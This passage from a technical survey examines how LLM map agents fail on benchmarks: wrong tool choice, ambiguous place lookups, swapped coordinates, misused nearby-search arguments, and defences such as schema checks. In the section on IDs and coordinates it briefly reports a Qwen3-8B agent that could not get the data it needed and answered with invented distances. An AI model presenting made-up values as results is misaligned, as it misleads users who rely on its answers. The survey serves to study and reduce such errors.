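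Song and colleagues gave every agent the user's city and location along with the question, so an agent may sometimes have already had information that the reference sequence included a call to look up. A model might also give the routing tool a famous landmark's coordinates from memory. Skipping a lookup in either case would lower recall without making the answer wrong, but the published scores don't show how often this happened. They also don't show how often agents made calls in the wrong order, because neither measure depends on order.

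### What extra calls cost, and when a missing call is harmless

An unneeded call takes time, may cost money, and uses one of the agent's limited steps. Its result usually stays in the record the model reads on every later turn. In tests on MapEval-API with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Hasan and colleagues found that OctoTools averaged six Google Maps calls and 38 seconds per question, while MapAgent averaged two calls and 15 seconds. At Google's current Essentials price, a thousand questions would cost $42 with six requests each and $14 with two.

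Making as few tool calls as possible is a poor goal. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 95 everyday tasks, such as finding tickets or summarising news. Claude Sonnet 4 used an average of 2.71 tools per task and succeeded on 78.95% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.99, so it used no tool on at least one task, and succeeded on 41.05%. Claude Opus 4 used the most tools, an average of 3.40, but succeeded less often than Sonnet 4, so more calls don't always help.

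Skipping a tool call that the reference solution makes is harmless when the agent gets the same fact some other way. *SING* (2026) describes an agent that had to find the straight-line distance between two national parks in Alaska. The reference solution used a national parks server and a server for running code, but the agent used neither. It tried a Google Maps server, found it unavailable, switched to one based on OpenStreetMap (a free map that volunteers maintain), and calculated the distance itself with the standard formula for points on a sphere. The grader gave the answer full marks.

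*TabAgent* (2026) suggests that substitutions between tools are common. It describes a small classifier that shortlists tools for an agent. Of the differences between the shortlist and the reference, 62% were optional tools or tools that another one on the list could replace, and only 7% were real omissions. The tools were for apps such as Spotify, so the shares may differ for maps. A map agent can often find a pharmacy through either of two searches, but if it never requests the opening hours and no other result contains them, it can't tell whether the pharmacy is open.

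### Location tasks in MCP-Universe

Long chains of tool calls give an agent more chances to leave something out. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 45 location tasks using a Google Maps server that has since been archived. In one task, the user is driving from Merlion Park in Singapore to the Petronas Towers in Kuala Lumpur and wants one stop, either a petrol station or a restaurant with a rating of at least 4.2. It must be the one closest to the midpoint of the route. The agent must compute the route before it searches for places, because the midpoint depends on the road. If it searches halfway along a straight line between the two cities, it may find real restaurants in the wrong area.

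Programs checked the answers, and a task counted as solved only if everything was right. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Location tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 15 of 45 | 33.33% |
| Grok-4 | 13 | 28.89% |
| o3 and o4-mini | 12 each | 26.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10 | 22.22% |
| GLM-4.5 | 8 | 17.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 13.33% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o | 4 each | 8.89% |

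With 45 tasks, each task is worth 2.2 points, so small gaps between models mean little. Luo and colleagues also made the tasks hard on purpose, replacing any that a model could easily do without tools or could solve consistently with tools within five tries. They published no breakdown of the location failures by cause, so we don't know how many came from choosing the wrong tool rather than from wrong places, bad arguments or faulty arithmetic.

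### Choosing among spatial operations in LimoBench

Recent models do far better when the tools are distinct and the questions precise. *LimoBench* (Choudhary, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has 82 questions about West Lafayette, a small city in Indiana. They cover seven operations: finding a place's coordinates, finding what lies at given coordinates, measuring a route, giving a compass direction, searching within an area, finding the nearest places, and matching two sets of places, such as finding every pair of a car repair shop and a pub within 200 metres of each other.

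Models that answer street-level questions without calling a tool are nearly always wrong. Without tools, GPT-6 Luna scored 3.1% on the 70 questions with plain wording, and more reasoning raised this only to 4.3%. The best model without tools, Claude Opus 5.5, reached 12.0%.

Choudhary and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Luna their own MCP server, Limo, which has 12 tools that each perform one operation. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy rose to 99.3%, and its average answer took 0.2 seconds longer. With Limo, models from several providers scored between 92.2% and 100%, except GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from 2025, which scored 73.6%. GPT-6 Luna had little trouble in this test even though some of Limo's tools are fairly similar, such as those that find the nearest places by straight-line distance and by travel distance.

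Most of the few errors that Choudhary and colleagues describe for GPT-6 Luna were in what it searched for, not which tool it used. In one question, it matched a category of place by name when it should have used the map's category tag. On 12 further questions with colloquial wording, it scored 95.8%, and its mistakes included picking the wrong Starbucks.

They also connected GPT-6 Luna to two rival servers that lack some of the tools.

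| Server | Accuracy | Calls per question | Tokens per question | Operations without their own tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limo | 99.3% | 2.66 | 19,200 | none |
| a-tsitanov | 75.8% | 4.10 | 46,900 | routes, compass directions, matching sets |
| NERV | 50.8% | 5.32 | 32,200 | compass directions, nearest places, matching sets |

An agent can appear to choose badly when the right tool doesn't exist. When no tool fit the task, the model tried to combine others, which took more calls and often failed. It scored zero on matching sets with NERV and zero on routes with the a-tsitanov server, even though the latter lets a model write its own database queries.

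The comparison favours Limo in several ways. The same team wrote the questions and the tools, and every operation in the test has a matching tool. A route answer has to be within 1% of the distance computed by GraphHopper, which Limo also uses for routing. NERV uses a different routing program, so its answer could fall outside that margin even if the model chose the right tool. The prompt also included an example of each operation.

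LimoBench's questions are short and explicit too, and most require no more than three operations, so the 99.3% doesn't show that GPT-6 Luna would do well on MCP-Universe's longer tasks. Nobody appears to have published results on those tasks for models from late 2026.

### How the number of tools affects the choice

In real use, an agent may have map tools alongside tools for email, calendars and files. Luo and colleagues tested this by connecting seven servers with 94 tools, most of them irrelevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4's success on location tasks fell from ten tasks (22.22%) to five (11.11%). This is limited evidence that the extra tools caused the drop, because even if the model lost five tasks and gained none, a split that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

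Two earlier studies cited in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) also found that function calling became less accurate as the list of tools grew or as similar tools were added. Long lists also use more tokens, because the model has to read every description. In an example from *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026), the definitions of 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, nearly three times what GPT-6 Luna used for an entire question with Limo.

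One solution is to search the catalogue first and show the model only the tools that seem relevant, but the search can miss the right one. Mo and colleagues built an agent that searched 527 tools and saw the top five matches. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell from 78.95% to 64.21% when it saw only the top match, and did not improve when it saw ten. Failed searches accounted for nearly half of the failures in the runs they examined from two Claude models. In one task, which was to convert a video to MP3, the search could miss a suitable tool because it was described as extracting audio tracks.

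Similarity between tools may matter more than their number. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies confusable options as the main reason that models choose less accurately from larger sets of skills (packaged instructions for a kind of task). *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found no consistent improvement from expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500, and attributes this to near-duplicates crowding out the right tool. If the same holds for maps, adding a second map service with its own place search and routing tools could cause more selection errors than adding the same number of calendar tools.

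## Looking up the wrong place

An agent can choose the right tools and still use them on the wrong place. Users refer to places by name, but many map tools work on IDs or coordinates, so the agent has to convert the name early on. A text search compares the name with the places listed on the map and ranks the matches, while a geocoder turns a street address into coordinates. Either can return a real place that the user didn't mean.

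Later steps rarely expose this mistake. Suppose a user asks when the Boots pharmacy near Leeds station closes and how long it takes to walk there, and the search returns a branch in the suburbs. PlaceDetails will return that branch's real opening hours, and TravelTime will return a real walking time to it. The agent uses the right tools and every call is valid, but the user gets a complete answer about the wrong shop.

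MapEval's PlaceSearch makes the mistake particularly hard to notice because it returns only the ID of the top match, without a name or address. The agent has to call PlaceDetails to find out which place the ID refers to, but it doesn't otherwise need that call to answer a question about travel time, because TravelTime accepts the ID directly.

Bao and colleagues traced a third of errors to mismatched search results. This roughly indicates how common it is for agents to look up the wrong place, though the category may also include other kinds of mismatch.

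*ReCoQA* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate lookups that fail with an error from those that don't. It contains 29,270 questions about housing in eight Chinese cities, such as which shopping centre is closest to a given housing complex. To answer a question like this, the agent writes a database query to get the complex's coordinates, then passes them to a map tool.

| Model | Query ran without an error (%) | Query returned the right result (%) | Ran, but with the wrong result (points) |
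|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 99.18 | 97.07 | 2.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 99.31 | 96.89 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.17 | 96.25 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.75 | 93.51 | 2.2 |

The better models wrote fewer broken queries than the smallest one, but they got wrong results without an error about as often. About two-thirds of Qwen3-8B's failed lookups produced an error, compared with about a quarter of GLM-4.5-Air's. Some of the queries that failed without an error may have returned nothing, which an agent could notice. The lookup is also easier than a live search, because the question normally gives the name as the database stores it.

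### Names that fit more than one place

Branches of the same chain are easy to confuse. In one of MapEval's questions, a user in Dhaka has to collect a cheque book from "Sonali Bank, BUET", the branch at a local university. If the agent shortens the search to "Sonali Bank", it may get a branch closer to the user's home and plan a workable trip to a branch that doesn't have the cheque book. A question in ReCoQA asks which of three shops in Wuhan is the shortest drive away, and two of the three are branches of Carrefour. An agent that drops the branch names could look up the same shop twice and compare it with itself. Recent models also make this kind of mistake. For example, GPT-6 Luna picked the wrong Starbucks in LimoBench.

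The wrong branch can be far away. In one example from *DisasterTD* (2026), a system that locates disaster photos using place names, the incorrect matches for "Little Buddy" were 9.6 and 17.9 km from the right place.

Towns share names too. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) found that 17.1% of the 51,249 names in a worldwide collection were ambiguous. Among the ten countries with the most ambiguity, the share of names that also belonged to another place in the same country was 9.3% in Brazil and 55.6% in the United States. Adding "USA" to a search would therefore leave more than half of the American names in the collection ambiguous.

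A full address would usually identify the right place, but users often don't give one. One of MobilityBench's example requests starts a route at "No. 60 Qinhe Road" without naming a city. Agents in that test have the user's city, but an agent without it has to guess the city or search without one. PlaceSearch's separate address argument also makes the model more likely to supply an address itself, as it did for the Giza pyramid, and later in the trajectory an invented address looks the same as one the user gave.

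A search may return part of a place when the user meant the whole, or the whole when the user meant a part. MobilityBench includes a request to drive from Tiananmen Square to Capital International Airport, which has more than one terminal. A route to the wrong terminal could make the user late. ReCoQA includes a question about the driving distance to Building 13 of one commercial complex, Building A2 of another and Building 8 of a third. If the search ignores the building numbers and returns only the complexes, the distances will be slightly off, or further off if a complex is large. The conflicting positions that agents got for Victoria University of Wellington may have a similar cause, since the university has several campuses.

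Translation can also change a place's name. Zhang and colleagues released their questions only in Chinese at first because they worried that automatic translation would distort the names of housing complexes. One of their English examples is about the drive from "the era of vision of Dongxihu District", apparently the name of a complex translated word by word. Another spells a complex's name by sound, as Shidai Meiju. A map service that lists only the Chinese name might find Shidai Meiju but probably not "the era of vision". Speech transcription can also replace a name with one that sounds the same.

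### IDs and coordinates that point elsewhere

After a correct search, the model still has to copy the place IDs into the next call. If it swaps two of the five IDs in the Tokyo question, the map returns real walking times between the wrong pairs of places. No map benchmark appears to count how often agents miscopy or invent IDs.

Models can invent values when a lookup fails. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent running on Qwen3-8B was asked which of three shopping centres was the shortest walk from a housing complex in Suzhou. It failed to get the information it needed and answered with the numbers 1.23, 2.34 and 3.45. An invented place ID is easier to catch than invented coordinates, because a random string will almost certainly match no place, while any latitude and longitude within the valid range is a real point on Earth.

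Tools also differ in the order of their coordinates. MapEval's data gives latitude first, so the Eiffel Tower is at (48.8584, 2.2945). ReCoQA gives longitude first, so a housing complex in Guangzhou is at [113.213789, 23.387683]. Swapping the Guangzhou pair produces an impossible latitude of 113 degrees, which a simple range check would catch. The same check would work for all eight cities in ReCoQA, since they all have longitudes above 90 degrees. But swapping the Eiffel Tower's coordinates produces a point in the Indian Ocean off Somalia, which would pass the check.

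An agent that swaps latitude and longitude can still get a believable answer. One MapEval question asks for the straight-line distance between the Eiffel Tower and Mont Saint-Michel, which is about 280 km. If an agent swapped latitude and longitude for both places, it would put both points in the sea and calculate a distance of about 424 km.

Finally, a correct ID can go out of date when a business closes or moves. This matters most for agents that save IDs for later conversations. MapEval can't test this properly because its sandbox still returns the stored record even if Google has retired the ID. PlaceSearch always uses the live service, so it may also return a new ID for a place stored under its old one. The agent would then get current data, while the answer key still depends on the old data.

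### Searches that never find the right place

Sometimes the intended place doesn't appear in the search results. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 135 map tasks with 20 tools from Amap and Google Maps. Each task gives several conditions describing a place that the agent has to identify. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the tasks from real tool results, then reworded any condition that revealed the answer in a web search.

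GPT-5 solved 54 of the tasks (40.00%) with the map tools and 44 (32.59%) with web search alone. OpenAI's o3, an older model, solved 55 with web search alone, so a model with map tools did not always do better than one without them.

Du and colleagues also looked at when errors occurred during the search. GPT-5 typically began with broad keyword searches, which returned many candidates with their IDs. It then fetched details for some of them, compared the three or four that fitted best, and checked its choice. Errors were most common in the first stage, when the agent failed to get the right place onto its list of candidates.

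The agents' search keywords were either too complex or too general. Suppose a user wants a quiet vegetarian restaurant with parking near a lake. A search for that whole phrase may return nothing, as happened with an overly restrictive search that Du and colleagues describe. A search for "restaurant" returns plenty of places, but the right one may not be among them. An overly general search is the harder error to notice, because the agent can still pick the best of the wrong candidates and check its details.

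A test outside maps found the same bottleneck. In *You Know What I Mean*, Fuchs, Katz and Goldberg (2026) gave agents 400 conversations between software developers. Each conversation referred indirectly to one item on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a phrase such as "the fix from yesterday". The agent had to find that item with search tools. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened because the right item never appeared in the search results. When it did appear, the models chose it 87% to 91% of the time.

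On a subset of 280 conversations, more searching helped Gemini 3 Flash, which succeeded 23% of the time with one tool call, 64% with up to six and 74% with up to sixteen. These percentages may not carry over to maps, because place names differ from references to code. Still, they suggest that an agent should try different search terms before it settles on a candidate.

### Merchant search in LocalSearchBench

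An error in the first lookup can spoil every later search. *LocalSearchBench* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 questions about local businesses in nine Chinese cities. The questions are multi-hop, meaning that later searches may depend on the results of earlier ones. In a constructed example, an agent must find a concert hall, then a restaurant near it, then a hotel near the restaurant. If the agent gets the wrong hall, it may find a good restaurant and a good hotel in the wrong part of town.

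The agents searched a database of about 1.35 million merchants, based on records from a large Chinese platform for local services. They could also search the web. By default they had five rounds, with at most one call to each tool per round. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether the merchants in the answer met all the conditions on a human-written list.

The best agent, using DeepSeek-V3.2, answered 35.60% of the questions correctly, and the weakest, using GPT-4.1, answered 18.47%. The models all date from 2025. For the three leading models, He and colleagues also measured how much each tool contributed.

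| Model | No tools (%) | Merchant search only (%) | Merchant and web search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.78 | 27.00 | 35.60 |
| GLM-4.6 | 7.89 | 23.89 | 32.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.33 | 23.11 | 32.34 |

Three experts then assigned causes to 580 failed runs of DeepSeek-V3.2. The largest group, 38.6%, involved erratic use of the tools, such as searching the web for a merchant. In 30.9%, the agent had no explicit plan for the sequence of searches. He et al. note that retrieval failures in these runs carried over into later steps because the agent did not check results or go back. Irrelevant material in long search results caused 18.8% of the failures, and queries that left out important conditions caused 11.7%.

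That last figure looks small beside Du and colleagues' finding that most errors begin in the keyword search, perhaps because the two studies sorted failures differently. He and colleagues sorted them by cause and Du and colleagues by stage. An agent without a plan will often write a bad query as well, so the two categories overlap.

LocalSearchBench barely tests whether agents confuse one branch with another. To protect privacy, He and colleagues replaced the merchants' names and altered their addresses, and they had already removed labels such as "XX Road Branch". The agent therefore never has to match a branch name in the question to one in the database. The search tool also reads the city from the question and searches only merchants there, so it can't return a business with the same name in another city.

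### Catching a wrong place

The simplest defence is to show the agent several candidates with their addresses. He and colleagues' tests of the search tool itself give an idea of what a single result can miss. They ran 27,360 queries and gave each a score of 1 if the first relevant merchant was at the top of the list, 1/2 if it was second, 1/3 if it was third, and so on. The average over the top ten results was 0.82. Let *p* be the share of queries with a relevant merchant at the top. Each of the others scored between 0 and 1/2, so:

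```
p  ≤  0.82  ≤  p + (1 − p)/2
```

This puts *p*, the share of these queries for which the top match is right, between 64% and 82%. A tool that returns only the top match, as PlaceSearch does, would have missed on the other 18% to 36%. Searches for a specific name should do better than searches for a merchant that fits a description, but the top match will still sometimes be wrong.

Long lists of results can also make an agent less accurate. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best when the tool returned 20 merchants, and its correctness fell by 3.7% when the tool returned 30. The tool also drew the longer list from a larger initial pool, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. For a named place, a handful of candidates is probably enough.

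A second defence is to favour results near the user or in the area the question mentions. The agent in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026), which finds the locations of places named in crisis reports, can add a country code to its search. LocalSearchBench goes further and excludes every other city. It doesn't report how much this helps, and a strict limit can exclude the right place. If someone in Leeds asks about a hotel in York, a search limited to Leeds can't return it.

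The agent can also compare the result with the question before using it. In MapEval this takes one call to PlaceDetails, which returns the address. The crisis-report agent has to state the context for each place it selects, such as "the earthquake happened in Buenos Aires", so a reviewer can check it. *DisasterTD* compares the photo with satellite images of the candidate locations, and reports much larger gains for ambiguous names than for clear ones.

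Distance is another easy check. When Zhang and colleagues built ReCoQA, they removed implausible questions, such as one about the walking time to a destination 20 km away. An agent could treat a similarly implausible result as a sign that it has the wrong place. These checks are harder with Google's current routing tool because its output doesn't include the names of the places it used. When a place name is ambiguous, it is therefore safer to run a separate search first, although Google advises against this.

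If the candidates still look equally likely, the agent can ask the user. This is most useful when the choice would change the answer, as with two branches on opposite sides of a city. But Song and colleagues point out that people who are driving or walking can't easily interact with a phone.

MobilityBench can't fully measure how often agents look up the wrong place, because it excludes ambiguous requests and clarifying questions. Its reference answers also depend on Amap's place lookups. If Amap ranks the wrong place first, the reference answer may contain the same mistake as the agent's answer, and the test would count the agent's answer as correct. Song and colleagues checked the reference results against historical data, which may have caught some of these errors.

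## Arguments that are invalid, or valid but wrong

After an agent picks a tool and identifies the place, it must still fill in the other arguments, such as how far to search and how to order the results. The service rejects a call whose arguments break the tool's rules, and the agent gets an error it can act on. When the arguments are valid but don't match what the user asked for, the service returns a normal-looking response to the wrong request.

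Nearby search shows the difference well because its arguments depend on each other. In MapEval, the agent supplies a place ID, a type of place, a ranking order and a radius. It must include the radius when ranking by prominence (roughly, how important a place is) and omit it when ranking by distance.

### One question, three calls

MapEval includes a question about how many shopping malls lie within 500 metres of Berlin Cathedral. An agent that already has the cathedral's place ID could write any of these calls.

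| | Rejected | Accepted but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `type` | shopping_mall | shopping_mall | shopping_mall |
| `rankby` | distance | distance | prominence |
| `radius` | 500 | none | 500 |
| What comes back | an error | the nearest malls, however far away | malls within 500 metres |

A model can easily write a call that the service rejects. When the user wants places close to the cathedral and gives a limit, the model ranks by distance to meet the first request and adds a radius to meet the second. According to RubyDoc.info's *Class*, a reference page for a Ruby library that calls Google's older service, this combination returns the error INVALID_REQUEST.

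The obvious fix, dropping the radius, makes things worse because the agent no longer gets an error like the one from the first call. Instead, it gets a list of malls, some of which may be kilometres away. An agent that simply counts them will probably give too high a number.

Ranking by prominence is a mistake when the user asks for the nearest place. Google's *Places Web Service Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the older service returned at most 60 results, and that a place ranked lower than 60th in prominence didn't appear even if it was closer. An agent asked for the nearest café to a busy station could send the user to a well-known one several streets away when there is another across the road.

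Sometimes the service changes an argument instead of rejecting it. The older nearby search had a maximum radius of 50,000 metres and reduced any larger value to that limit. For searches without a keyword or name, the only kind MapEval's tool offers, the maximum also varied with the density of the area, according to RubyDoc.info. A user who asked for hospitals within 80 km would have got results from a smaller circle. An error would have been more useful, because the agent could then have told the user about the limit.

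### A tool description that contradicts itself

The agents in MapEval learned these rules from the tool's entry in the prompt, which Dihan and colleagues published in full. The entry gives conflicting default rankings, distance in the schema and prominence in the description.

Suppose a model is searching for prominent restaurants within 500 metres. The tool's description gives prominence as the default ranking, so the model supplies the radius and leaves out the ranking. But the tool actually defaults to ranking by distance, which can't be combined with a radius, so the call is invalid. If the model leaves out the radius too, the call is valid but returns the nearest restaurants rather than the prominent ones.

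Prominence was the default in Google's service, so the MapEval tool's description was probably copied from Google's before the tool's default was changed. Nobody has published a count of the errors this caused, and a model that always specifies the ranking avoids the problem. But a researcher who reads only the trajectories would blame the model for a mistake caused by the documentation.

Tool descriptions can also omit defaults. *MCPToolBench++* (Fan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the schema for a Google Maps directions tool that requires only an origin and a destination. The schema lists four allowed travel modes but doesn't specify a default. A model could omit the mode for someone on foot and get a driving time from a valid call.

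### Google's current rules

Google has since changed how nearby search works. Its *Nearby Search (New)* covers the search area, its *Method* reference covers the ranking, and its migration guide lists what happened to each old argument.

| | Older nearby search | Current nearby search |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | required with prominence, forbidden with distance | required with either ranking, up to 50,000 metres |
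| Ranking | prominence (default) or distance | popularity (default) or distance |
| Keyword | supported | not supported |
| Filter for places open now | supported | not supported |
| Further pages of results | supported | not supported |

Under the current rules, a Berlin search that ranks by distance within 500 metres is valid and correct if all the malls fit in one response. Leaving out the radius no longer works, because it defaults to zero and the developer has to set a larger value. This design is better because a mistake that used to produce a believable list should now produce an error.

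A model's training data may include many examples of the old service, so the model may still omit the radius when it ranks by distance, or write "prominence" where the new service requires "popularity". Google's MCP server for agents has no separate nearby search, so these rules matter mainly to developers who build their own tool on top of the new service.

The new version also makes other mistakes possible. It replaces the single `type` argument with four, which include or exclude places by any of their types or only by their primary type. A search for places whose primary type is "restaurant" can miss one whose primary type is "Mexican restaurant". The new version also lacks the filter for opening status, so an agent looking for a pharmacy that is open now has to check the hours itself.

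### Nearby search scores in MapEval

Dihan and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier under the older rules. The best score on the 83 nearby questions was 74.70% with the data supplied and 55.42% with tools. Different models achieved those scores, so the 19-point gap understates how far some models dropped. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro shared the top score with the data supplied, but fell to 40.96% and 30.12% with tools. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best with tools, scored 73.49% with the data supplied.

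The loss was larger for nearby questions than for any other answerable type. The averages below cover the 11 models tested on both versions.

| Question type | Average, data supplied (%) | Average, with tools (%) | Change (points) | Change for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby places | 65 | 32 | −33 | −18 |
| Routes | 64 | 41 | −23 | −11 |
| Facts about a place | 59 | 50 | −9 | −5 |
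| Trips with several stops | 40 | 40 | 0 | +22 |

This pattern fits the idea that misused arguments caused many of the failures. Nearby search takes the most arguments of the five tools, and Dihan and colleagues report that misused arguments particularly affected nearby questions.

But the answer key may also have contributed. One question asks how many restaurants near St. Lawrence Market in Toronto are open on Monday, with options from two to five, but gives no radius. The key depends on a list of 20 restaurants in the supplied data. A search with a different ranking or radius could return different restaurants and change the count, so an agent could search sensibly and still be marked wrong.

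Switching the scaffold from ReAct to Chameleon raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on nearby questions from 22.89% to 54.21%, slightly above the 53.01% it scored with the data supplied. Dihan and colleagues credit Chameleon with fewer argument errors and fewer endless loops, but they don't measure the two effects separately.

### Why valid calls still lead to wrong answers

MobilityBench tested newer models, all from 2025, and they rarely made invalid calls. Schema compliance, the average share of valid calls per question, ranged from 94% to 99%, but final pass rates ranged from 54% to 69%.

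These percentages have different units, so we can't subtract one from the other, but they do put a limit on how many failures format errors could explain. For Gemini 3 Pro under ReAct, an average of 1.3% of the calls in each question were invalid. Suppose no question took more than five calls. A single invalid call would then be at least a fifth of the calls in its question, which gives:

```
questions with an invalid call  ≤  5 × 1.3%  =  6.5%
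questions the agent failed      =  100% − 69.1%  =  30.9%
```

Even if every invalid call led to a wrong answer, format errors would account for at most about a fifth of the failures. If some questions took ten calls, the upper limit would rise to 13% of questions. The true share is probably well below either figure, because a ReAct agent can read the error and send a corrected call.

Small models are a partial exception. Under ReAct, 5.5% of Qwen3-4B's calls were invalid. By the same arithmetic, up to 28% of its questions could contain an invalid call. It failed 46% of all its questions, so format errors could be a major cause of its failures.

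The format of a call is also easier to get right than its values. The format rules are the same for every question, and Song and colleagues gave the agents the tools' schemas, but the correct values depend on what the user meant. A drive to the zoo, for example, needs different arguments if the user wants to avoid highways, but the call is valid either way.

One measure in MobilityBench comes closer to this problem. It compares the requirements a model extracts from the request, such as places, times and preferences, with a reference list, and gives credit only for an exact match. Under ReAct, the models matched the list on 87% to 93% of questions. On the rest, they missed, changed or added at least one requirement, and a valid call can pass such a mistake on to the answer.

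Better extraction of the requirements didn't guarantee better answers. Gemini 3 Pro extracted them correctly on 89% of questions under ReAct and 95% under plan-and-execute, but its final pass rate was six points lower under plan-and-execute. Song and colleagues also name "parameter filling" as a measure of tool use, which seems to be the measure needed here, but their main results don't include a score for it.

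Fan and colleagues checked the argument values in tool calls made by five models, all from 2025 or earlier. The models had 500 map tasks and 32 tools from Google Maps, Amap and Baidu Maps. The researchers first compared each call with a reference call, checking the tool, the required arguments, and each argument's type and value. Then they ran the call and used a language model to judge whether the result was right.

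| Model | Match with the reference call (%) | Right result when run (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-coder | 78.3 | 30.5 |
| Qwen2.5-max | 73.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 36.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 60.9 | 20.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.2 | 27.5 |

The gap between the columns includes more than valid but wrong calls. Many calls failed because of problems with the services, such as dropped connections, and some tools were more reliable than others. A good call can also be penalised for differing from the reference, for example when a model passes two addresses straight to a route tool and the reference converts them to coordinates first.

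Some rejections were also hard to recognise. Fan and colleagues describe servers that returned status code 200, which normally means success, with a message such as "Geocoding failed" in the response. A scaffold that checks only the status code would treat the failed call as successful.

### What MapAgent's error table can show

Hasan and colleagues published a table of MapAgent's errors on the three forms of MapEval and on MapQA, a set of questions generated from OpenStreetMap. The last column below is calculated from their accuracy scores for GPT-4o on the test that uses map images and for GPT-3.5 Turbo on the other tests.

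| Test | Wrong module (%) | Wrong tool (%) | Wrong arguments (%) | All three (%) | Wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapEval-API | 1.33 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 3.55 | 33.7 |
| MapEval-Textual | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 2.62 | 27.1 |
| MapQA | 0.89 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 4.23 | 44.4 |
| MapEval-Visual | 2.50 | 0.66 | 1.20 | 4.36 | 31.1 |

On MapEval-API, argument errors were slightly more common than either of the other two kinds of error. If the percentages were shares of questions, all three kinds together would account for about a tenth of the wrong answers.

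The error rates may not be shares of questions. A rate of 1.46% on 300 questions would be 4.4 questions, so the figure can't be a count from one run. It could be a share of tool calls or an average over several runs. Hasan and colleagues don't say which, and they don't say which backbone model the table describes.

The paper also doesn't define what counts as a wrong argument. MapAgent's nearby tool searches within 20 km unless the model sets a radius. If the user asks for places within 500 metres and the model omits the radius, the tool searches 1,600 times the requested area without reporting an error. We can't tell whether the table would count that call as an error. If it counts only calls that failed visibly, the 1.46% figure excludes most of the errors relevant to this section.

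The table therefore can't show that the problem of wrong arguments is nearly solved, or what caused the other wrong answers. Those may have come from poor map data, faulty arithmetic or mistakes in the answer key.

### Checks that catch invalid calls

Schema validation, the simplest remedy, catches a radius written as "near" before the call reaches the map tool, but not a radius of 5,000 metres when the user said 500.

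Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid call. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among many candidates. The decoder removes every candidate that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest. If the schema allows only "distance" and "prominence" as rankings, the model can't write "nearest" as the ranking.

In MapEval, though, the forbidden combination of distance and radius satisfies the schema, because the rule against it appears only in the description. A stricter schema would offer two alternatives:

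```
either  rankby = "distance", with no radius
or      rankby = "prominence", with a radius from 1 to 50,000
```

With this schema, a constrained decoder could never produce the rejected Berlin call, but it could still produce the wrong call that was accepted. Once the model writes "distance", the schema doesn't let it add the 500 metres, so the tool would accept a wrong call instead of returning an error.

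Lists of allowed values have the same weakness. They help when one value clearly matches the user's words, as TRANSIT matches "by train". If someone asks about a trip by electric scooter, the model has to choose between modes that don't fit, and the route it gets back may include roads or paths the user can't take.

A model can also invent a value when the user's request doesn't supply a required argument. For example, if a user asks for restaurants near an airport without giving a radius, the model has to pick one because the current nearby search requires it. The radius it picks affects which restaurants the user sees.

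### Better error messages and descriptions

An error message can help the model repair a call if it explains the rule. "INVALID_REQUEST" indicates only that something is wrong. A more useful message for the Berlin question would be "Radius is not allowed when ranking by distance. To keep the 500-metre limit, rank by prominence." If the model were instructed only to remove the radius, it would lose the 500-metre limit and get the wrong list.

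The error messages from the map services in Fan and colleagues' tests varied widely in quality. One was a request for a more detailed address, which gives the agent something to try. Another reported only an unknown error. Even with a good message, the agent needs another turn to correct the call, and it gets no error message when the service accepts a wrong argument.

Clearer descriptions can prevent both kinds of error. In MapEval, the description should give the same default as the schema and explain when to use each ranking, for example "Use prominence with a radius to find places within a limit. Use distance to find the nearest place." This would make the descriptions longer, and the 32 map tools in MCPToolBench++ already take up about 13,000 tokens, or 401 per tool on average.

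Nobody appears to have tested any of these remedies on a map agent while keeping the model and the rest of the scaffold unchanged. Chameleon's gain came from a whole new scaffold. Based on the MobilityBench arithmetic, if the agent makes no more than five calls per question, validation and constrained decoding could raise Gemini 3 Pro's pass rate by at most 6.5 points, even if they removed every invalid call. The agent would still fail about a quarter of the questions.

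Newer models seem to have the same remaining problem, as GPT-6 Luna's searches for the wrong thing in LimoBench suggest.

Catching these errors requires comparing the call with the user's request. A simple program could check that a distance in the request also appears in the call, after converting units. It would catch the missing radius in the Berlin example and a radius of 5,000 metres. It wouldn't help with the request for restaurants near the airport, which gives no distance to compare. In that case, the agent can state in its answer the radius it used, so the user can ask for a wider or narrower search.

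## Misreading the data a map tool returns

An agent can find the right place, send the right arguments, get correct data back and still answer wrongly. When a user asks how far away a place is, which direction it is in, or how many cafés are open, the model has to work out the answer from the coordinates, opening hours and lists of places that the tool returns, often without running code.

Bao and colleagues examined 68 wrong answers. In 7 of them (10.3%), the agent carried out every step correctly but then picked the wrong option. Their scaffold calculates distances and directions with fixed tools, so a plain ReAct agent probably makes this kind of mistake more often.

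### The distance between two points

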